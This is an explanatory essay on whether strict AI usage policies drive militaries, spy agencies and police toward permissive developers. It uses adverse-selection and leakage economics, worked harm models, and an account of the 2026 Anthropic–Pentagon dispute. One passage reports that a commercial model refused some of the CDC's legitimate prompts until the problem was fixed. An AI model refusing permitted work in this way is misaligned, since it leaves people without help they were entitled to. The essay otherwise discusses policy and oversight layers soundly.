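# Do the Most Sensitive Customers End Up with the Least Restrictive AI Developers?

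## What is the claim, and how do AI developers limit what customers may do?

Most developers of large AI models publish a usage policy, a set of contract rules on what customers may not do with the models, and the larger developers also build limits into the software. These restrictions differ from company to company, and customers sometimes reject them. In the best-known case, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, in 2026 after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. An appeals court let the blacklisting stand (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

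A refusal of this kind may not prevent the use that the developer objected to, because the customer may buy from someone else. If that happens regularly, it creates a selection effect in which sensitive customers move from strict developers to permissive ones. Sensitive customers are those whose use of AI could cause grave harm if it went wrong or if they abused it. A strict developer refuses some lawful uses of its models, while a permissive developer accepts any lawful use. Both terms describe a developer's contract terms, not how safe its models are.

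The claim that this effect exists and does harm has four links:

1. Some developers forbid certain uses of their models.
2. The customers who want those uses are often the ones with the highest stakes, such as armies, intelligence agencies and police forces.
3. Those customers take their work to another developer.
4. The developers that receive the work are less careful than the ones that lost it.

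Each step in this argument can fail. Developers might converge on the same terms, leaving customers no reason to move. The forbidden uses might matter so little to an army or a police force that it accepts the limits and stays. A customer that wants to leave might find no good enough substitute and drop the project. And a developer with a permissive contract might still run better filters, or watch its customer more closely, than the strict developer did. Judging that last possibility requires knowing what the limits consist of.

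### Three layers of limits

A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, filter and monitor requests while the model runs, and write prohibitions into the contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the government, covers all three. It also explains in unusual detail how a model works inside a military network, and neither side disputed the technical facts that follow.

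Training shapes how the model responds to everyone. The developer rewards some responses and penalizes others until the model declines, say, to help with a chemical weapon. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, described such standards in a statement that Amnesty International published, saying it aims to keep its commercial models from facilitating violence, persecution or mass domestic surveillance. Trained refusals are part of the model, so they still apply when it runs on a network that the developer cannot reach. But the model can lack the context to recognize misuse. A request to match two lists of names and addresses looks the same whether it comes from a hospital or a secret police force, and a user can break a forbidden project into steps that each look harmless. Models can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial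 version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. National security agencies get separate models, called Claude Gov.

Filters and monitoring work on the traffic between user and model. A filter can score each prompt or answer for risk and block the riskiest, while monitoring can detect patterns across many requests that no single request would reveal. Google says it enforces its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* with a mix of automated systems and human reviewers. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. Developers can also change a filter without retraining the model. But these controls require the developer to see the traffic, or someone else to run the filter on its behalf.

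Contract terms are the only layer that can directly restrict the purposes a customer uses a model for. They can forbid using an ordinary capability, such as summarizing documents, for an objectionable end. But they don't detect breaches, and a developer can end the contract or sue only if it learns of one.

On a closed network, which the customer runs with no connection to the developer, the balance between these layers changes. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. Anthropic also could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in place. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before approving it. The district court therefore called the usage policy for military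 work a "purely contractual limit". Such a limit can still have value, because officials and their lawyers may honor a promise that nobody outside can check. The Pentagon's determination to remove the terms suggests that it expected to be bound by them.

A developer can keep more control by serving the model from its own cloud systems. OpenAI describes this arrangement for its military contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Even then, filters protect only to the extent that the contract lets the developer keep them on. Axios reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

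Resale adds another difficulty because government agencies often get a model through a cloud company or inside a defense contractor's product, so the developer may not deal directly with the final user. Developers try to extend their rules to these users. Anthropic's terms for government sales through resellers require the customer to follow the usage policy and answer reasonable questions about its use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require the company's approval for any intermediary that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for every application that contains a model. With each intermediary, the developer relies more on others' honesty and record-keeping.

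### What "any lawful use" means

"Any lawful use" is a contract standard that lets the customer do whatever the law allows, with no further limit from the developer. Some contracts word it as "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it Pentagon policy on January 9 in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". By May the Pentagon had announced deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

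A serious argument for the standard is that elected legislators write the law and courts interpret it, whereas nobody elected the managers of an AI company. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI leaves hard choices about force and privacy to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law, although it names some uses it will not support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of the argument. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

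One reason a developer might refuse a lawful use is that its model may not be good enough for it. Amodei thought current models were too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and thought they might one day prove critical to national defense. A statute cannot settle whether a model is reliable enough, and the developer may know more than the customer about how its model fails.

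What counts as "lawful" can also change. A contract that defines its limits by outside law in effect lets the Pentagon interpret them, as Lawfare argued about the language OpenAI disclosed. The Pentagon writes some of the rules itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons is a policy, not an act of Congress, and the Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use* points out that the Pentagon can change many such rules whenever it likes.

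The plainest example of a gap in the law is the government's purchase of data. Police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But phone apps collect similar records, and data brokers sell them to anyone who pays, including government agencies, which need no warrant to buy them. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in slides for California's privacy agency, call this the data broker loophole and estimate that the federal government spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, on brokers' data. FBI Director Kash Patel testified in March that the bureau buys commercially available information, as FedScoop (2026) reported. The FBI later noted that he had not referred specifically to location data, according to FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance*. In the military, US Special Operations Command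 bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app, according to Tech Policy Press.

Until recently, there was a practical limit on what an agency could do with such purchases, because someone had to link a location trail to a name, and the name to a browsing history, for each person of interest. Amodei worries that AI can do this automatically for an entire population, combining individually harmless records into a full picture of anybody's life. The Federation of American Scientists likewise warned that the practical limits of surveillance could shift even if the government had obtained every dataset legally. A customer with an any-lawful-use contract could run that analysis if the law permits it. Anthropic would not agree to it, and OpenAI later added a clause on purchased data to its military contract.

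Whether the law permits it is disputed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden called the FBI's purchases a violation of the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, while Senator Tom Cotton defended them. Until Congress or the courts settle the question, the buyer's lawyers decide in practice whether it is legal.

### The main kinds of sensitive customer

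Armed forces buy a great deal of AI that has little to do with weapons. Google told the Washington Examiner, for *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, that its work for government agencies includes logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance. A company has reason to pick mild examples, but the Pentagon's own plans also include giving three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The same plans also call for AI agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

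Amodei said that, to his knowledge, Anthropic's two limits had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models. If he is right, the contested uses were a small part of what the military wanted. But a customer that leaves over a narrow limit can take all its other work with it, so far more than the disputed uses may move to less restrictive developers.

Intelligence agencies buy help sifting and interpreting what they collect. Even a strict developer can evidently accept quite a lot of national security work. Anthropic wrote exceptions to its general policy that let selected agencies carry out legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance to expose covert influence campaigns or warn of military activity. The district court found that by January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

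The conflict is more direct with police forces, because much of investigators' work is identifying and tracking people. Law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's surveillance limits, according to a Semafor report cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. An immigration agency may want to use Claude both to recommend decisions on people's immigration or asylum status and to suggest whom to arrest or detain. The same Anthropic policy allows the first use if a qualified person reviews the recommendation, but forbids the second in law enforcement.

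Nuclear laboratories do exceptionally serious work, and far less of it is public. Amodei says Anthropic was the first leading developer to deploy models at the US National Laboratories, and he lists modeling and simulation among Claude's national security uses. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, had projects that used Claude until March 2026, when it ordered its teams to pause them.

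Foreign governments buy some of the same products, and developers restrict these sales by country as well as by use. OpenAI has given European Union bodies and eight countries, including Japan, Germany and Australia, access to its models for cyber defense, according to its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). It also gives selected allies a model for public health and biodefense. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

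### What the published policies forbid

Four leading American developers publish general policies that cover weapons or surveillance in some form. Anthropic's current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, and OpenAI's took effect on November 20. Elon Musk's xAI now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the four.

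| Developer and date of policy | Weapons | Surveillance | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 12, 2026 | Bans developing, designing or testing weapons of any kind, including software for targeting and fire control | Bans tracking people without consent, facial recognition and predictive policing | May tailor limits for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate |
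| OpenAI, November 20, 2026 | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, conventional ones included | Bans unauthorized monitoring and profiling, and real-time biometric identification in public | Case by case; national security, intelligence and police uses need its approval |
| xAI (SpaceXSI), August 14, 2026 | Bans biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons; no clause on conventional weapons, but a general ban on critically harming human life | Bans espionage, stalking and violations of privacy; no clause on surveillance by governments | No clause for government customers |
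| Google, December 17, 2024 | No clause on weapons; bans content that facilitates violence | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Possible where public benefits outweigh the harms |

These texts alone would mislead anyone trying to sort strict developers from permissive ones. Google's ban on monitoring people without consent is about as broad as Anthropic's, but its Pentagon contract reportedly covers any lawful government purpose. According to Tom's Hardware, the contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. In 2025, Google also removed most of a 2018 pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance, as The Daily Beast reported in *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons*.

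The stricter companies' public policies also differ from their private contracts. OpenAI's general policy bans using its services for weapons, but its national security principles do not rule out work on targeting, provided that humans exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Anthropic bans weapons software for the general public, but by the end of its talks with the Pentagon it was insisting on only two restrictions.

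So the published rules mostly bind customers who buy on standard terms. A small police department that signs up online has to accept the ban on facial recognition as written, while the Pentagon negotiates its terms. One therefore has to look in the negotiated contracts for the difference between a strict developer and a permissive one.

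## Is this adverse selection, and when would it do harm?

In economics, adverse selection occurs when one side of a deal knows something the other doesn't, and this draws the worst risks to a contract or drives good sellers out of a market. The selection effect would have a similar result, since the most dangerous customers would gather at the least restrictive developers, but an army buying AI doesn't hide its identity from the developer.

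### Hidden quality and hidden risk

The theory of adverse selection starts with Akerlof's (1970) example of used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. The owner of a used car knows whether it is any good, but the buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car for sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

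Trade can stop altogether in Akerlof's model. In a dollar version of his example, the values owners place on their used cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. At $500, the cars on offer are worth an average of $375 to buyers, who again refuse. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less on average to buyers than the price, so none sell.

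In insurance, the customer knows more about the risk than the insurer does. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. When the premium goes up, the healthiest people drop out first, so the insurer is left with sicker customers and has to raise the premium again.

Insurers can respond by designing contracts that make customers reveal their risk, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper on that year's Nobel Prize in economics, calls screening through self-selection. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, analysed insurers competing in this way for high-risk and low-risk customers. A single policy for everybody cannot last, because a rival can attract the low-risk customers with slightly less cover at a lower price. If there is a stable outcome, it has two policies.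 High-risk customers buy full cover at a high price, and low-risk customers buy a cheap policy that pays only part of a loss. The cheap policy has to cover little enough that high-risk customers don't want it. The burden of separating the two groups therefore falls on low-risk customers, who go without the full cover they would have liked.

### What rejecting a ban reveals

A developer's usage policy could separate customers in the same way. A ban on mass surveillance matters much more to a customer that plans to carry it out than to one that never would. If customers cared about nothing else, only those with forbidden plans would reject the ban, so the developer could identify them even though none would admit to such plans if asked. Lecture notes from MIT pair Akerlof's result with a rough inverse, the full disclosure principle. Under this principle, people with good news have a reason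 to share it, so others assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

Rejecting a ban is much weaker evidence that a customer has a forbidden plan when many customers with harmless plans also have reasons to reject it. Suppose that one customer in ten has a forbidden plan, and that all of these customers reject the ban. If 5% of the other customers also reject it, a customer that rejects the ban has a 69% chance of having a forbidden plan. If 80% of the others reject it, the chance is only 12%, barely above the 10% that the developer would have assumed before offering the contract.

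The Pentagon gave reasons of this kind. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Yet the Pentagon would not sign a ban on either. *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) quotes a post in which Parnell objected to letting "any company dictate the terms" of the military's operational decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the same objection, according to Lazarus (2026).

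An army can also have practical reasons to resist limits it never expects to reach. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service could change what a military can do. A customer may also want to keep its options open in case its plans change. In an interview with Pirate Wires, Michael denied any wish to spy on Americans but made clear that the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons capability, and he mentioned the proposed Golden Dome missile defense.

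The refusal was more revealing on surveillance. According to press accounts relayed by The Decoder, the final disagreement centered on the analysis of bulk data on American citizens. Michael reportedly pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data. This may have been legal, and the Pentagon may not have regarded it as mass surveillance. But if the accounts are right, the negotiation showed, as the public statements had not, that Anthropic's limit would have ruled out something officials wanted to be free to do.

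### When nothing is hidden

Much of the time there is no hidden information to uncover. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, both sides knew what they disagreed about. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) notes that the Pentagon routinely buys products that kill people, and that its needs reasonably include lethal weapons. On this view, the dispute was on the surface a normal negotiation, in which a buyer with unusual requirements looks for a seller willing to meet them.

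This is sorting. Rothschild and Stiglitz note in a footnote that if insurers already know each customer's risk, the market splits into separate markets, one for each level of risk. Akerlof made a similar distinction when he compared the market for lemons with the old rule that bad money drives out good. He called the comparison imperfect because people can presumably tell good money from bad.

A refused AI customer is more like an audit client than an insurance customer, because an auditor can resign and leave the client to find a replacement. Earlier research had generally found that clients whose auditors resign are risky. Catanach, Irving and colleagues (2011), in *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations*, found that the largest audit firms are more selective than smaller ones about accepting such clients. Risky clients can therefore collect at smaller firms even though the new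 auditor knows that the old one resigned.

AI developers also differ from insurers in who bears the losses from risky customers. An insurer that attracts bad risks pays their claims, so it must raise its prices or leave the market. Lenders also lose money on bad risks. Akerlof quotes a description of the Indian village moneylender, who "asks no inconvenient questions" and lends to people who could not otherwise borrow. The moneylender can do this because he knows his clients well. An outsider who tries to undercut him attracts the bad borrowers and loses money. If a police force misuses an AI model, however, most of the harm falls on the people it watches or arrests. The developer may suffer a scandal or a lawsuit, but nothing forces it to raise its prices in proportion to the danger. A permissive developer could therefore keep serving the riskiest customers at a profit for years.

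The developer's hidden information may matter more than the customer's. Customers can read a contract, but they can't easily judge how well a model's safeguards work. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) sets up an experimental market with this problem, in which some poor AI systems match the good ones on measured accuracy but fall short in another respect. If buyers can't see the difference, a developer that spends more on safeguards earns little for it. Careful sellers would then lose out, which is adverse selection in Akerlof's original sense. This could happen even if every developer offered the same contract.

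"Adverse selection" is usually a loose description of how customers move between strict and permissive developers. This sorting can do just as much damage even if nobody hides any information, because the damage depends on where the customers end up and how much harm each developer prevents.

### Customers who prefer the strict developer

Selection can also be advantageous, meaning that the safest customers are the keenest to buy, the reverse of Akerlof's prediction. In *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, De Meza and Webb (2001) explain that this can happen because cautious people are more likely than people who are comfortable with risk both to take precautions and to want insurance. Economists who later tested real insurance markets found adverse selection in some, no sign of it in others, and advantageous selection in a few.

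Sensitive customers might behave like the cautious insurance buyer. A nuclear laboratory has far more to lose from a faulty answer than a marketing firm does, so it may prefer a careful supplier. Agencies that fear scandal might welcome a contract that forbids the uses most likely to cause it. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a strict developer, was the only company supplying AI for use on classified systems when the dispute came to a head. So limits don't always drive sensitive customers away, but this case doesn't show that they attract them. The Pentagon may have bought Claude for its abilities, or because it came through Palantir, a data analytics firm that already worked with the military. The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) dates Anthropic's work as Palantir's subcontractor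 to 2024.

A customer can do high-stakes work without being reckless, and the two traits could have opposite effects on which developer it chooses. Careful agencies might stay with strict developers while careless ones leave. A count of the sensitive customers that stayed could then look reassuring even though the few that left were the most dangerous.

### Sorting and the race to the bottom

In sorting, customers move between developers whose limits stay the same. In a race to the bottom, developers loosen their limits to win or keep customers. People debating trade and pollution have long distinguished between the two. Grether and de Melo (2004), in *Globalization and Dirty Industries*, describe a fear that countries will lower their environmental standards to attract investment, and a separate fear that dirty industries will move to countries where standards are already low.

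*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI race that begins when one company cuts its safety testing to release a product sooner. Its competitors feel pressure to do the same, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, with nobody much further ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the idea on people playing a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game was about speed and had no customers, so it supports the idea of a race but provides little evidence about where sensitive customers go.

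A single large buyer can also start a race. The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) argues that its contract requirements can become de facto rules that spread beyond military systems. If every developer accepted any lawful use, the race would end, and so would the selection effect, because customers would have no stricter developer to leave. Selection can also lead to a race, if a developer that has lost customers loosens its terms to win them back.

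Detecting sorting requires tracking who buys from whom, while detecting a race requires comparing each developer's terms over time and asking why they changed. In 2025, Google removed most of its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. That could be part of a race, but by itself it is not evidence that any customer switched developers.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical market of 100 customers, ten are sensitive and could each cause 100 units of harm. The other 90 are ordinary and could each cause 1 unit. A strict developer prevents 60% of the harm its customers could cause, and a permissive developer prevents 20%. We can use these invented numbers to compare ways of dividing the customers between the two developers.

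If each kind of customer splits evenly, each developer has 5 sensitive and 45 ordinary customers, who could together cause 545 units of harm. The strict developer lets through 40% of that, or 218 units, and the permissive one lets through 80%, or 436, for a total of 654.

Now suppose all the sensitive customers go to the permissive developer and all the ordinary ones go to the strict developer. Expected harm rises 28%, to 836, even though the strict developer now serves 90% of customers.

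| Arrangement | Harm through the strict developer | Harm through the permissive developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of customer split evenly | 218 | 436 | 654 |
| Sensitive customers at the permissive developer, ordinary ones at the strict | 36 | 800 | 836 |
| Sensitive customers at the strict developer, ordinary ones at the permissive | 400 | 72 | 472 |
| Even split, after the strict developer loosens its limits to match | 436 | 436 | 872 |

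A strict developer's market share is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it prevents. Each sensitive customer that leaves it adds 40 units of harm, while each ordinary customer that joins removes 0.4, so it would take 100 new ordinary customers to make up for one lost sensitive customer. Advantageous selection, in the third row, gives the best result of the four. The last row is a race to the bottom, which does slightly more harm here than sorting because the ordinary customers lose protection as well.

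The result depends heavily on how much harm the strict developer can prevent among sensitive customers. The example assumes that it prevents 60% of harm for every customer. That figure is probably too high for a closed military network, where the developer can't see the traffic or switch anything off. If the developer prevented only 30% of the harm from sensitive customers, the even split would produce 804 units of harm, and moving to 836 would increase harm by only 4%.

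### The break-even for one customer

A developer decides whether to serve a particular customer, not how all customers are distributed among developers. The result of that decision depends on what the customer does next.

Let H be the harm the customer could cause, s the share of that harm the strict developer would prevent, and p the share the permissive developer would prevent. Let f be the replacement rate, the share of refused work that another supplier does instead.

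If the strict developer serves the customer under its limits, the expected harm is (1 − s)H. If it refuses, a share f of the work goes ahead at the permissive developer, and the expected harm is f(1 − p)H. Refusing does more harm than serving when f(1 − p) is greater than 1 − s, or in other words when

f > (1 − s) / (1 − p).

With s at 0.6 and p at 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If a customer could cause 100 units of harm, serving it under limits leads to 40 units. Refusing it leads to 24 units if another supplier picks up 30% of the work, and 64 units if another supplier picks up 80%.

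Environmental economists met the same problem when governments regulated only some polluters. Production and its emissions can shift to the unregulated firms, which economists call leakage. Fowlie (2008), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, showed that if the regulated firms are the cleaner ones, total emissions can end up higher than with no regulation. Her simulations suggest that this can happen but usually doesn't. In an earlier version, Fowlie (2007) modeled a cap on greenhouse gases from electricity generation in California that exempted producers outside the state. Higher emissions at the exempt producers canceled 62% to 65% of the cuts. Overall emissions still fell by about 3%, compared with 9% to 10% if the cap had covered every producer. For steel under the European Union's emissions trading scheme, *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete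 Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative leakage estimate of 25% to 30%, or possibly much higher.

These figures measure emissions, so they can't be used directly as replacement rates. In the notation above, leakage corresponds to f(1 − p)/(1 − s), the harm that reappears elsewhere divided by the harm the refusal removed. A refusal increases total harm when this ratio exceeds 100%. With the example's values, leakage of 62% to 65% would correspond to a replacement rate of just under a third. Fowlie also found that leakage generally grows as an industry becomes more competitive, which suggests that a refusal by one of two capable developers would achieve more than a refusal by one of ten.

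The formula applies only if the strict developer can keep its limits while serving the customer, and often it can't. Metz reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to sever ties with Anthropic unless it allowed all lawful uses, so he did not offer the company the choice of serving the Pentagon under its full limits. If a strict developer drops its limits and then prevents no more harm than its rival, serving the customer leads to (1 − p)H. Refusing leads to f(1 − p)H, which is never more and is less whenever some of the work goes undone, so the argument that refusal backfires fails in this case.

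In a middle case, the developer gives up its contract terms but keeps better technical safeguards than its rival. If it would still prevent 30% of the harm and its rival would prevent 20%, the threshold is 0.7 divided by 0.8, or about 0.88. Refusing would then do more harm only if more than about 88% of the work went ahead elsewhere.

The threshold also rises to 1 if s and p are equal from the start. In that case, a strict contract prevents no more harm than a permissive one, so there is no reason to worry about where the customer goes. If the permissive developer is the safer one, refusal reduces harm even when the replacement rate is 1.

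This analysis covers only harm and leaves out any good the work would do, which may be considerable for an army or an intelligence agency. It also doesn't settle whether "someone else would do it" is a good excuse, a question that economists have studied too.

### Three conditions to test

For the selection effect to do harm in the way the theory describes, three things have to be true:

1. Substitutes exist, so that refused work goes ahead with another supplier.
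2. Permissive terms go with weaker safeguards.
3. The strict developer's limits restrain real conduct.

Whether substitutes exist is the easiest of these to check, by finding out whether a refused project continued, how soon, and whether the new supplier did the job as well. A signed contract with a competitor isn't enough evidence, because the new model may be worse at the task or take months to install. Military markets are also harder to enter than most. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites a national commission's conclusion that the Pentagon is so slow and bureaucratic that working with it would be economically irrational for many start-ups. Such barriers lower the replacement rate at first, but they matter less for a large company that can wait or already has government contracts.

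Developers often publish their terms but not most of their safeguards, so it is much harder to establish whether permissive terms go with weaker safeguards. Since a permissive contract doesn't prove that a developer is careless, the evidence has to come from the models and how the developers run them.

The last condition depends on what the customer would have done without the limit. If the Pentagon truly had no interest in the two uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out, the limits prevented almost nothing, so losing them did little harm. Losing a limit also does little harm if a law already forbids the use and officials obey it, or if the customer would have signed the ban and ignored it.

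Limits on surveillance are more likely to restrain something agencies would do, because AI is removing practical obstacles such as the shortage of linguists and analysts that CEPA, a policy institute, describes. An agency with no mass surveillance project today may have one in five years, so the limit's value is hard to measure from its current plans.

### What changes over time

The break-even formula treats the replacement rate as fixed, but it is likely to rise as other suppliers adapt. Suppose a customer could cause 100 units of harm every year, nobody can replace the strict developer in the first year, and a permissive developer takes over all the work after that. With the values used above, refusing prevents 40 units of harm in the first year and adds 40 in each later year, so the gain is gone by the end of the second year. A refusal can therefore look like a success at first but increase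 total harm in the long run, although the delay might give lawmakers time to act.

The developer that leaves loses revenue that helped pay for research and safeguards. Its staff lose touch with the customer's problems, and their security clearances may lapse. If it later wants to return, or if a new government would accept its limits, it may have to start almost from the beginning. An official ban, such as the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic, makes returning even harder. That designation bars a supplier from certain defense systems on security grounds.

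Losing one large customer can also lead to losing others. *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks* (Francis, Mehta and Zhao, 2015) found that local offices of leading accounting firms that lost a major client went on to lose more clients in the same industry over the next two years, while offices that gained one attracted more. If AI suppliers follow the same pattern, an agency that leaves a strict developer could lead other agencies to leave too.

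When one developer replaces another, its engineers learn how the customer works, its products become part of daily routines, and the customer grows reluctant to switch. The Pentagon discovered how dependent it had become on Claude when it reviewed its own use. Michael described the discovery as a shock that led to the break with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). A permissive developer could become just as hard to replace, and it might then have less reason to improve its safeguards.

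But a developer can also learn to be more careful from experience with dangerous work. If the permissive developer learned to prevent 40% of harm instead of 20%, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67, and refusing would be less likely to backfire.

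## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In about seven months, the Pentagon moved its classified work from Anthropic, a strict developer, to suppliers that accepted any lawful use. The selection effect predicts this kind of move. But the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers, and two federal courts have disagreed about why.

### Two years under the old terms

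US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon added the Claude Gov models in March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's usage limits as a security risk in this period. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A month later, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches.

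Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work banned lethal autonomous warfare, mass surveillance of Americans, and some other uses. So a sensitive customer can accept a strict contract for years, at least when it has no good alternative. The Pentagon had none on its most sensitive classified systems until February 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said it would have been one even without the dispute.

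### The demand for all lawful uses

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed expanding the military's use of Claude by adding it to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI. According to the district court, officials told Anthropic that it would have to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

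Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Amodei doubted Claude's reliability in autonomous warfare and also warned that, when used for surveillance, Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

Michael's account of a December 4 meeting helps explain the Pentagon's resistance. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Still, a commander has an obvious reason to reject a contract that could require calling a software company during a battle.

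Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 made the demand a general rule for AI contracts, with a deadline of July 8. From then on, a strict developer could not expect to keep Pentagon business by offering a better model or a lower price. Hegseth had made permissive terms a condition of doing business with any Pentagon office, rather than leaving individual offices to move gradually towards permissive suppliers.

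Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other vendors to choose from, and that they had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

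He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

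### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar departments six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

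The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk, dated March 2, and Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1.

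Civilian agencies moved faster, with the Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Veterans Affairs among those that ended or suspended their use of Claude within about a week. They were following the president's order, so their departure is weak evidence that strict terms drive customers away.

### Who took the work

Other developers had already begun making agreements with the Pentagon. Elon Musk's xAI reached one in February. OpenAI announced a deal at the end of that month, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for work on classified networks. One of them, Reflection, had not yet released a model, so its agreement didn't show that it could replace Claude.

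Smaller companies benefited too. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that defense AI start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals, combatant commanders and wealthy investors.

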